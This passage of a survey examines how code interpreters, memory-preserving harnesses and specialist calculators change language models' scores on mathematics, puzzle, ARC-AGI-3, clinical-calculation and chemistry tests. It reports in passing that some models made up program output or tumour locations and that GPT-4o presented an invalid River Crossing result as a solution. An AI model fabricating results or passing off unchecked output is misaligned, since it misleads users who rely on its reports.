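Lin and Xu then tested whether code helped only on problems suited to computation. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each Omni-MATH problem from 1 (cannot be solved by computation) to 5 (a textbook algorithm solves it directly). The advantage from code was largest on the highest-rated problems, but it was still about 9 points on those rated 2.5 or lower. The model being tested may have used code to try out conjectures on these lower-rated problems. But a program could check the answer to every problem, so few can have been as abstract as their low ratings suggest.

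### How much of this was training?

The 15.4 percent combines the effect of Python with the effect of further training, so it does not show what Python adds to fixed weights. The scores without Python come from Qwen3-8B as its developer released it. The scores with Python come from a version that Lin and Xu trained further by reinforcement learning, with three passes through 10,000 problems, while it could run code. They also trained a version without code on the same problems, which would have been a fairer baseline, but they left it out of the comparison at up to 256 attempts.

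Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) provide some of the missing evidence in *PRUNETIR*, where they gave Python to the released Qwen3-8B. The table shows their results alongside Lin and Xu's, in percent correct on a single attempt.

| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Released weights, no Python | 63.3 | 51.8 |
| Released weights, Python | 62.1 | 51.9 |
| Released weights, Python, better handling of failed calls | 72.7 | 60.9 |
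| Weights after further training, Python | 78.3 | 68.4 |

On these figures, simply connecting an interpreter to the released model did not raise its score. The two teams sampled from the model differently, so a difference of a point or two means little, but a true gain of 15 points would be hard to miss.

The third row shows that a model can also get more from the tool without training. Zhang, Song and colleagues found that wrong answers on AIME 2024 had an average of 14.6 failed calls, against 2.0 for right answers. Hard problems may cause both failed calls and wrong answers, so the correlation alone is weak evidence that failed calls lead to wrong answers. They then changed the harness to remove failed versions of a program from the model's context once the model had corrected it. If the model could not correct the program within two more turns, the harness discarded the whole attempt and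 let it try again, and after repeated failures it told the model to reason by hand. The score rose by 10.6 points on AIME 2024 and 9.0 points on AIME 2025, with no change to the weights. Some of this gain may come from the extra tries, which a model reasoning only in text did not get.

*Learning to Use Tools* (2026) compared a model with and without a tool on Countdown puzzles, in which the solver must combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning on the same training budget, the version without the tool scored 50.6 percent and the version with it scored 56.6 percent. With 16 attempts, the scores were 66.6 and 74.0 percent. Training had raised the score of the version without the tool from 26.4 to 50.6 percent, a gain about four times as large as the 6 points added by the tool.

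Training can also change which problems a model can solve at all. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with the same search tool before and after reinforcement learning, allowing 64 attempts at each question. On 100 questions that needed one search to build on another, the trained model could solve five that it could not solve before, and could no longer solve one. On 100 mathematics problems attempted without a tool, which the training had not covered, it gained three and lost three. A few such changes can therefore happen by chance, which might explain Lin and Xu's nine lost problems but not a net gain of 70.

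### Scores for the same model with and without Python

A cleaner measure tests the same weights with and without tools. Cheng and colleagues provide this for TRICE-4B and TRICE-30B, which they made by training two Qwen3 models to use Python. That training could have made the no-tools scores a poor baseline. When the smaller model was trained only on solutions that used code, it became much worse at reasoning in words, and its score on BeyondAIME without tools fell from 54.3 to 34.1 percent. It wrote programs that it could not run, made up their output and often ran out of tokens. Cheng and colleagues prevented most of this by mixing in solutions without code. After reinforcement learning, both models did at least as well without tools as the originals on every test except AIME 2025, where TRICE-4B scored 79.2 percent against 82.5 for the original.

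OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini provide two more pairs of scores. OpenAI (2025) reported their AIME 2025 scores with Python at their release in April, and *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (OpenAI, 2025) reported their scores without tools in August. OpenAI had trained both models to use tools, so each pair shows how much Python adds to a model with that training. In the table, the gap is the distance between the score without tools and 100 percent, and the share closed is the fraction of it gained with tools. HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, IMO-AnswerBench contains olympiad problems with short answers, and APEX 2025 is a set of olympiad problems on which most open models score close to zero.

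| Test | Model | No tools | With Python | Gain in points | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | TRICE-4B | 79.2 | 96.7 | 17.5 | 84% |
| AIME 2025 | o3 | 88.9 | 98.4 | 9.5 | 86% |
| AIME 2025 | TRICE-30B | 89.2 | 99.2 | 10.0 | 93% |
| AIME 2025 | o4-mini | 92.7 | 99.5 | 6.8 | 93% |
| HMMT 2025 | TRICE-4B | 71.3 | 86.7 | 15.4 | 54% |
| HMMT 2025 | TRICE-30B | 81.7 | 92.5 | 10.8 | 59% |
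| BeyondAIME | TRICE-30B | 71.0 | 82.5 | 11.5 | 40% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | TRICE-30B | 72.3 | 80.3 | 8.0 | 29% |
| APEX 2025 | TRICE-30B | 0.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 17% |

OpenAI warned against comparing the AIME scores its models earned with Python to those of models without tools, because a computer makes the exam much easier, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) repeats the warning. This is a good reason not to rank one model's score with tools against another's without them, but it matters less here, where the aim is to measure how much easier Python makes the exam for the same model. A greater worry is that the two scores in each OpenAI pair come from announcements four months apart, and other details of the tests may have changed.

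On AIME 2025, the gain from Python fell from 17.5 points for the weakest model to 6.8 for the strongest. The stronger models made fewer errors without tools, but Python still eliminated most of those errors, and the share it eliminated if anything rose slightly. GPT-5 scored 94.6 percent without tools, so no tool could have added more than 5.4 points. A shrinking gain on a test like this therefore reflects the limit on scores more than any decline in the tool's usefulness.

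Python helped TRICE-30B less on IMO-AnswerBench than on BeyondAIME, although the model's no-tools scores on the two tests were about the same. The most likely reason is that olympiad problems depend more on finding an idea and less on checking cases. On APEX 2025, Python gave a large gain in points, but the model still solved only one problem in six, up from none without it.

Python raised TRICE-30B's score on BeyondAIME from 71.0 to 82.5 percent. A Qwen3 model with nearly eight times as many weights scored 71.8 percent without tools, only slightly more than TRICE-30B without Python.

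The tool's contribution is harder to measure on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems written by mathematicians. In August 2025 OpenAI published FrontierMath scores only with Python (26.3 percent for GPT-5 and 15.8 for o3) and HMMT scores only without tools, so neither test shows how much the tools added. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6 percent on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, up from 83.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also gives no separate score without tools, so readers cannot tell whether Astra needed code for most of these problems or only a few.

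## Long procedures and unfamiliar games: keeping track of state

Some tasks are easy to understand but take hundreds of steps. The solver knows what to do at each step but must not lose its place. Tower of Hanoi is the standard example. It has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, which start stacked on the first peg in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

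To free the largest disk, the player must first move the other n − 1 disks to the middle peg, and must later move them all again to put them on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then

M(n) = 2 · M(n − 1) + 1 = 2^n − 1

Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575. A program that lists the moves stays the same length however many disks there are:

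```
def hanoi(n, start, spare, end):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, start, end, spare)
        print(n, start, end)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, start, end)
```

This is a clear case of Lin and Xu's token-budget theorem, since each extra disk roughly doubles the written answer.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested models without tools on Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding or jumping forward. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the moves.

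Even models that reason at length before answering scored nearly zero on every puzzle once the puzzle was large enough. On Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. Near that point the models also began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit in how these models reason.

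Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, blamed the format of the test instead. A move takes about 8 tokens, so a 13-disk solution needs about 65,500, more than the 64,000 the models could produce. Small errors also add up. Even at 99.99 percent accuracy per move, a model has only a 44 percent chance of getting through all 8,191 moves. Other critics had pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people.

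In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But they rejected the output limit as an explanation for the collapse, and they seem to be right about this. An eight-disk solution takes only about 2,000 tokens, and models typically made their first wrong move around move 40. In River Crossing, models mostly failed with just three pairs, which need 11 moves.

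The buildup of small errors explains more. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, solved 18.2 percent of eight-disk puzzles. If every move is equally likely to go wrong, that implies 99.3 percent accuracy per move, which would give a success rate of 43 percent with seven disks and 3 percent with nine. An error rate below 1 percent per move can therefore produce what looks like a sudden drop in success. However, with a constant error rate, the first mistake would come at about the same move whatever the number of disks, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. Nor can a tiny error rate explain why it went wrong after about four moves in River Crossing.

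Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it. Accuracy on Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping still collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before, so not knowing a method cannot have been the only problem on these two puzzles.

An obvious complement to this test would let the model find the method and have a computer carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues chose not to do this. They argue that programs for these puzzles are well known, so running one would reveal nothing about a model's ability to reason through the steps, just as allowing software would defeat the purpose of an exam on integration by hand. That is a good reason to exclude tools from a test of unaided reasoning, but someone who wants to know what a system can do also needs the test with tools.

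### The same puzzles with an interpreter and a scratchpad

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, ran that test on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and on their counterparts that do not reason at length, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3. Each model attempted each puzzle size five times. In the Python condition, the model wrote a program whose output counted as the answer, so it never had to copy out thousands of moves.

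In the scratchpad condition, the model could write its answer in up to five instalments. Between instalments it kept only its notes, such as which disks were on which peg. The table gives the number of successes in five attempts.

| Puzzle | Model | No tools | Scratchpad | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 9 disks | All four | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Blocks World, 9 blocks | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
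| Blocks World, 9 blocks | Qwen 3 Thinking | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Blocks World, 9 blocks | Qwen 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Blocks World, 9 blocks | DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| River Crossing, 5 pairs | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| River Crossing, 5 pairs | The other three | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checker Jumping, 3 of each colour | All four | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With Python, all four models solved Tower of Hanoi on every attempt at sizes up to 13 disks, the largest tested. The gain depended on a computer running the program, because when the models wrote code and then worked through it themselves, none of them solved nine disks. The output limit does not explain this failure either, since a nine-disk answer takes about 4,100 tokens and even the most restricted model could write 8,000. Supplying the algorithm had not helped either. Together, these results are strong evidence that the models had a method for solving Tower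 of Hanoi but could not carry it out.

With Python, each model's score on a given puzzle was also the same at every size from 3 to 13, presumably because a program that worked for three blocks would work for thirteen too. In Blocks World, the two reasoning models wrote a working program every time. The other two usually did not, so they now had trouble choosing the method or writing it down correctly, rather than carrying it out.

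The scratchpad helped much less. With seven disks, it seems to have lowered DeepSeek-R1's score from five successes to three, though with only five attempts this could be chance. A model that writes its solution in instalments still has to get the same number of moves right, and a mistake in its notes makes the moves that follow wrong too. In Blocks World, however, the scratchpad let DeepSeek-R1 solve puzzles with 11 blocks in four out of five attempts, although it had never solved one with more than five blocks without help.

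The River Crossing scores are less reliable. Song and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 also succeeded four times out of five with 7, 9, 11 and 13 pairs. They say they kept Apple's boat sizes, but with those sizes these puzzles have no solution. Either the boat was larger than stated or the checker accepted invalid answers. If the checker was wrong, the result for five pairs is doubtful too.

Khan and colleagues provide better evidence that Python helps with River Crossing. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed with five pairs and sometimes answered that solvable puzzles were impossible. With Python, both o4-mini and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not reason at length, solved puzzles of up to five pairs by searching the possible crossings.

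With 20 pairs and a boat for four, a full search was no longer practical, and both models started with a faulty plan. GPT-4o used Python to carry out its plan and presented the invalid result. o4-mini used Python to simulate its plan, saw it fail and switched to one that worked. These were single conversations, so they are weak evidence of how often either model would succeed. But they show that an interpreter can help a model choose a method if the model uses it to check its ideas.

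Checker Jumping is the strangest case, because the models failed to solve it even with Python. With three checkers of each colour, the board has only 140 possible arrangements, and a short program could search them all in an instant. So either the models misread the rules when they wrote their programs, or there was an error in how the test read or checked their answers. All twenty attempts at the smallest version failed, which makes the second explanation hard to dismiss. Song and colleagues instead conclude that some hard reasoning tasks are still out of reach.

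### ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

Unlike these puzzles, whose rules the models knew from the start, the games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 turn-based games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The player has to press buttons to find out what they do, work out the goal and carry what it learns from one level to the next. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 percent, as Buntz (2026) recalls in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

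ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's top score was 62.7 percent in the standard harness and 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter, a second harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. The two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so it is fairer to compare scores within each row of this table.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gain in points |
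|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

At maximum effort, the adapter closed 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score. It also cost less, about $17,000 against $26,000. The sizes of the individual gains are uncertain because ARC Prize does not average scores over several runs, and the standard harness's low score at low effort looks like an oddity. Still, the adapter scored much higher at every setting.

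The weights, the games and the available actions were the same in both harnesses, and neither gave the model a code interpreter or a search engine. The harnesses differed in how much of the model's earlier work remained available to it. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and uses compaction, which replaces an overlong conversation with a summary.

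OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why this matters, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

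Reasoning harder on each turn did not make up for the lost history. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort in the standard harness. If the model does no private reasoning at that setting, the adapter has none to preserve, so the gain must come from something else, perhaps compaction. Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize gives separate scores for preserved reasoning and compaction.

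The choice of harness can also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI listed Astra's 99.9 percent beside 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the standard harness. In that harness, Astra leads Sol by 54.9 points. The other 37.2 points of the 92.1-point gap come from changing Astra's harness and effort setting.

### Is the adapter a tool?

The adapter is a memory aid, not a tool in the sense used here. The model does not call it, and it adds no calculation or facts about the game. It preserves only what was already in the model's context or reasoning, and the harness controls when that information is kept or summarised.

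Other memory aids are closer to tools. In Codex, OpenAI's coding software, Astra can keep notes and search its own earlier context windows, which OpenAI offers as an alternative to repeatedly summarising the same work. *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026) gave models playing the detective game Clue an external table of the remaining possibilities. The paper reports fewer incorrect deductions with the table, but GPT-4o-mini made them at a similar rate with or without it.

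ARC Prize also ran Astra with a real tool, a sandbox where it could execute code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of a model and its tools, partly because the people in its tests had no code interpreter or scratchpad.

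Whether the adapter's gain counts as an improvement depends on which harness is the natural baseline. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning during a task and runs them that way in its products. On this view, the standard harness handicaps the models, much as blocking the zoom tool did in Ma and colleagues' experiment, and the adapter removes that handicap. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this reading, but ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepts part of it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rejects harnesses built for the test but accepts general settings open to every customer if testers report them clearly. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness to treat all companies' models alike, and because it thinks a truly general system should manage with its own notes.

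### Forgetting and misunderstanding

Astra seems to lose most of its missing points in the standard harness because it loses track of earlier steps. With the same weights, it could work out nearly every game once it had its earlier reasoning to build on. Some of those points may have been lost on levels it finished, though, because the score rewards efficiency. Trying a button again to relearn what it does lowers the score even if the model finishes the level.

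Memory explains less of GPT-5.6 Sol's difficulty. Retained reasoning and compaction closed only 29 percent of the gap between its score and a perfect one. They closed 72 percent of the gap to the average human tester, whose score OpenAI estimates at 48 percent. The remaining gap must have come from something other than the discarded history, such as poor exploration or wrong ideas about the rules.

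ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes failures of both kinds, though it treats them all as failures to understand the game. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed by its fourth step that one button rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never planned to turn the container and then pour. A model that loses its reasoning after each move could easily fail this way, although it might also have failed with its reasoning intact.

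In another game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, and it kept clicking on targets instead. A better memory would not have helped, because the belief it remembered was false.

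## Clinical calculations and cancer cases: medical software

For a clinical calculation, a model has to recall a published formula exactly and find values that may appear anywhere in a patient's notes, whereas a school word problem supplies every number and takes only everyday knowledge to set up. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests models on more than 1,000 clinical calculations from 55 popular medical calculators. Each problem requires the right formula or scoring rule, the right patient values and correct arithmetic.

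Some of these calculators add up points. The HEART score, for patients with chest pain, gives one point for an age between 45 and 64 and two for an older patient, along with points for other signs of heart trouble. Others are equations. The Cockcroft–Gault equation estimates how fast the kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from the blood:

creatinine clearance = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × blood creatinine)

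Weight is in kilograms and creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, and for women the result is multiplied by 0.85. For a 70-year-old woman who weighs 60 kilograms and has a creatinine level of 1.2, the result is 41.3 millilitres per minute. If the model forgets the factor for women, the result is 48.6. If the laboratory reports her creatinine as 106 micromoles per litre and the model enters 106 without converting it, the result is 0.5. A Python interpreter would do the arithmetic correctly in all three cases, including the two in which the model's mistake makes the result wrong.

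### Interpreters and purpose-built calculators

In 2025, Goodell and colleagues compared several ways of helping language models with clinical calculations. Ahn (2026) reports in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* that calculators built for each task cut wrong answers from 88 to 16 percent for agents based on Llama, a family of open models from Meta, and from 64 to 4.8 percent for GPT-based agents. These are relative reductions of 82 percent and more than 90 percent. Without the calculators, retrieving reference text or running code helped less.

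An experiment in *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) suggests why. A small Llama model with fixed weights worked on 940 problems from a cleaned version of MedCalc-Bench, either unaided, with Python, with the relevant formula retrieved for it, or with both. Another language model then counted the errors, and one answer could contain several.

| Type of error | Unaided | Python only | Formula only | Both |
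|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or invented formula | 757 | 776 | 211 | 170 |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 91 | 318 | 74 |
| Wrong value taken from the notes | 301 | 416 | 213 | 237 |
| Missing value | 308 | 430 | 142 | 131 |
| Clinical meaning misjudged | 305 | 318 | 238 | 223 |

Python eliminated nearly four fifths of the arithmetic errors but none of the formula errors. Wrong and missing values became more common, perhaps because less of the model's answer went to working through the notes. These counts are approximate, since the grading model's judgments matched those of medical experts only 73 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the type of error. The accuracy results are consistent with the counts, at 64.7 percent with both aids, 53.1 percent without Python and 25.6 percent without the formulas.

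A purpose-built calculator already contains the formula, so the model only has to pick it and fill in the values. Unlike a blank Python program, the calculator can also specify which values it needs and in what units. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Precision oncology*, describe the same division of labour in scoring ovarian tumours, where accuracy improved when a language model picked out the relevant features and a fixed algorithm did the scoring.

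A larger test also suggests that missing formulas are the main problem. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, tested GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on 1,100 problems. Adding the calculator's specification to the prompt raised its score from 51.9 to 81.5 percent. Python was available both times, so the gain came from the specification. Krohn-Grimberghe used a stronger model on the problems that GLM-4.6V still failed and estimated that the highest achievable score is about 94.7 percent. If so, the specification closed 69 percent of the gap between the original score and that maximum.

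Some of that gain may not reflect better medicine, because several clinical formulas have more than one valid version and the specification shows the model which one the answer key uses.

### Checking the calculators

Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in MedCalc-Bench's own calculators, some of which had produced wrong answer keys. One program misspelled "liver disease", so patients with that condition didn't get the points for it. Another program, which converts opioid doses to an equivalent dose of morphine, multiplied the strength of fentanyl patches by 0.13 instead of 2.4, so the dose looked about 18 times smaller than it was. A faulty calculator repeats the same mistake every time the faulty rule applies, whereas a language model's mistakes vary from patient to patient.

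This matters more as language models begin to write the calculators. *AgentMD* describes a system that produced more than 2,000 calculators from the abstracts of medical papers. In a sample of 100, the calculators passed 91.6 percent of their tests.

In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write each calculator, tested it on eight random problems with known answers, and let the model correct it up to four times. They acknowledge that eight problems may not cover every branch of a scoring rule. A rare combination of symptoms could still trigger an error the tests missed.

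### Reading the notes and choosing the calculation

With these calculators, Zhong and colleagues' system got 86.7 percent of the 1,100 MedCalc-Bench problems right. They had also trained a small model to extract values from the notes, so this result does not show what calculators add to fixed weights. It does show how much small reading errors matter. The extracted values were correct 97.5 percent of the time, but a calculator needs about six of them on average. If errors were independent and any one of them spoiled the answer, the expected score would be

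0.975^6 ≈ 86 percent

This is close to the actual score, though in practice some errors occur together and some do not change the answer.

Points-based scores often require clinical judgement as well. For example, a doctor may have to decide whether a trace of fluid in the abdomen counts as ascites (abdominal fluid build-up). In Wang and colleagues' tests, retrieved formulas and Python raised GPT-4o's accuracy on equations from 43.9 to 64.4 percent, but on points-based scores only from 43.1 to 51.0 percent. With a single worked example and no tools, the model reached 62.2 percent on the points-based scores. Wang and colleagues suggest that the example showed the model how to turn a patient's notes into points, which a formula alone does not.

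MedCalc-Bench questions also specify what to calculate. In practice, a doctor may ask only how much danger a patient is in. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 118 tasks of this kind for *MedMCP-Calc* and gave 23 models general-purpose tools (a patient database, a search engine and Python) but no ready-made calculators. Even with these tools, only 33.9 percent of the results from the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, were correct, though it chose 66.7 percent of the calculators each task needed and found 71.1 percent of the required patient data. GPT-5 ran Python about once in every 17 tasks. Zhu and colleagues did not test the models without tools, so how much the tools helped is unknown.

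### Real patient records

MedCalc-Bench uses published case reports and invented notes, which are usually tidier than hospital records. *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 255 patients at a German heart centre. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, calculated scores for the risk of stroke, of bleeding, and of death after heart surgery. Two cardiologists independently established the correct values, and a third settled disagreements.

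The table compares three ways of using the models with the scores the patients' own doctors recorded. Agreement measures how well the risk categories matched the cardiologists', where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The error is a root mean square, which gives extra weight to large mistakes.

| Method | Agreement | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.32 | 5.81 |
| Retrieved literature and a fixed calculator | 0.39 | 1.85 |
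| Expert instructions and a fixed calculator | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Treating physicians | 0.31 | 1.34 |

The models working alone did worst on the surgical score, EuroSCORE II. It adds up weighted facts about the patient to get a number y, then converts y into a risk of death:

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−y)

If y is −3.5, the calculated risk is 2.9 percent. If a slip in the addition makes y −2.5, the calculated risk becomes 7.6 percent, which puts the patient in a higher category. A fixed calculator prevents such slips, which probably explains most of the fall in error from 5.81 to 1.85. Some of the fall may come from the retrieved literature, or from asking the model about one item at a time.

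However, agreement hardly improved until experts wrote instructions for reading the records, such as inferring diabetes from a blood-sugar measurement even if the discharge letter did not mention the diagnosis. Much of the judgement in the best system therefore came from the experts who wrote its prompts.

The comparison with physicians needs some caution. The physicians' scores came from notes written during routine care at one hospital, while the cardiologists who set the standard used a form with detailed definitions. The same research team designed the form and the system's instructions, which may have favoured the system.

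### An agent for cancer cases

Cancer care often depends on scans and tissue slides as well as numbers. Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, connected GPT-4 to several specialist programs and tested it on 20 fictional patients, most with cancers of the digestive system. GPT-4 could call:

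- GPT-4V, a version of the model that accepts images, to write reports on scans
- MedSAM, which outlines a tumour on a scan so that its area can be measured
- models that predict three genetic features of a tumour from a tissue slide
- OncoKB, a database of cancer mutations and the drugs that target them
- Google, the medical literature index PubMed and a calculator

After the tool calls, the harness always searched about 6,800 medical documents for relevant passages, and GPT-4 wrote an answer with citations.

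For one patient, GPT-4 had MedSAM measure a tumour on two scans taken at different times, then used the calculator to find that its area had grown by a factor of 2.14. For another patient, it used a slide model to confirm a suspected mutation in the BRAF gene and looked up treatments for it in OncoKB.

The agent's answers included 87.2 percent of the items an oncologist would expect, compared with 30.3 percent for GPT-4 alone. Ferber and colleagues call this main result decision-making accuracy in their abstract, but it measures completeness. They listed 109 expected items, such as specific drug combinations or diagnostic procedures, and counted how many appeared. The agent covered 95, closing 82 percent of the gap between GPT-4 alone and full coverage. Four clinicians graded the answers independently, and the majority grade counted, with ties going to the worse grade. The team drew up the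 list without seeing the answers, but the grading was not blind.

The clinicians also graded each of the agent's 245 statements, because a complete answer can still contain mistakes. They judged 223 correct, 16 wrong and 6 potentially harmful. Of the 257 citations, 194 (75.5 percent) supported the statement they accompanied, 59 were irrelevant and 4 contradicted it.

The cases required 64 tool calls, and GPT-4 made 56 of them successfully, or 87.5 percent. It never attempted the other eight, and it made two unnecessary calls, which failed. For some of the 64, the question specified which tool to use. Older open models did much worse with the same tools. Llama 3 70B completed 39.1 percent of the required calls and sometimes invented tumour locations, while Mixtral 8x7B completed only 7.8 percent.

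### Perception, knowledge and measurement

GPT-4 alone received no images, so it could not tell whether a tumour had grown between two scans, and it sometimes wrongly answered as if it had. GPT-4V and the slide models turned images into text or predictions that GPT-4 could use. MedSAM and the calculator provided measurements, and OncoKB, the search engines and the stored documents provided current medical knowledge.

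Ferber and colleagues did not remove these tools one at a time, so we cannot tell how much of the 56.9-point gain came from each. They also wrote the cases to require the tools, so GPT-4's baseline was low partly because information was withheld from it. Giving a model the images directly, without the specialist programs, would have shown more clearly what those programs added.

A perception tool can also introduce errors. GPT-4V's reports left out details and contained mistakes. Ferber and colleagues had no expert outlines to compare with MedSAM's. The slide models were trained on the same public collection that supplied the test slides, so they might do worse on slides from another hospital.

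A model can misinterpret an accurate measurement. MedSAM measures area, but the usual criteria for tumour growth are based on diameter, and their main threshold is a 20 percent increase. If a tumour keeps its shape, a 30 percent increase in area is only a 14 percent increase in diameter. A model that compared the increase in area with the 20 percent threshold would wrongly conclude that the cancer had progressed.

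### What 20 cases cannot show

Twenty cases are too few to rule out serious but uncommon failures. A failure that affects one patient in ten has a 12 percent chance of never appearing in a sample of 20. The six potentially harmful statements made up 2.4 percent of all statements, but if each concerned a different patient, they affected 30 percent of the patients.

Ferber and colleagues ran each case once, restarting only when the model refused to answer, so the results do not show how much the advice would vary between runs. Each case was a short, prepared history with one or two scan images that a radiologist had selected, whereas a real patient may have hundreds of documents. The study did not compare the agent with oncologists or measure whether its advice would help patients.

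Newer evidence is less encouraging for agents that must handle a wider range of cases. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026) found that current agent designs brought only modest gains and used more than ten times as many tokens. On one set of clinical cases with images, accuracy was 29.2 percent. Ferber and colleagues' agent may have gained so much more because its tools closely matched its cases.

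## Chemistry: specialist software and expert judgement

Ferber and colleagues' cancer agent follows a design that chemists had already tried. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) built ChemCrow by connecting GPT-4 to 18 tools. A few are general, such as web search and Python. Others look up a molecule's structure from its name, calculate its weight or predict the product of a reaction. Safety tools check for explosives and for substances on chemical weapons lists, and ChemCrow stops if it finds a match.

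GPT-4's weights stayed the same, and it learned about the tools only from the prompt. On its own, it could not reliably turn a systematic chemical name into a structure, a task ordinary chemistry software does exactly. ChemCrow predicts reactions by calling a separate neural network built for that purpose.

### One task, run five times

In an earlier version of the paper, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) gave ChemCrow the same textbook question five times. The question was what 1-chloro-4-ethynylbenzene, a small molecule with a triple bond between two carbon atoms, turns into with each of two palladium catalysts, and why the results differ. Both catalysts help hydrogen attach to the triple bond. With Lindlar's catalyst, a weakened form of palladium, the reaction stops at a double bond, while with ordinary palladium it continues to a single bond.

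ChemCrow worked through the question in four steps:

1. GPT-4 sent the molecule's name to a lookup tool, which returned `C#Cc1ccc(Cl)cc1`. This is SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text. The # stands for a triple bond.
2. GPT-4 called the reaction predictor once for each catalyst. The correct products are `C=Cc1ccc(Cl)cc1`, where = stands for a double bond, and `CCc1ccc(Cl)cc1`, where the first two carbons share a single bond.
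3. It searched the literature and the web for the reaction mechanisms.
4. It wrote an answer comparing the two products.

The predictor gave the right products in all five runs. In two of them, however, GPT-4 misread the second product as having a double bond, then explained a difference in shape that does not exist.

Bran and colleagues count only those two runs as wrong, but all five contain a smaller mistake. In each, the first product is labelled "cis", meaning that certain groups lie on the same side of its double bond. Both atoms attached to one end of that bond are hydrogen, so the product has no cis or trans form.

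### Chemists and an automated grader disagree

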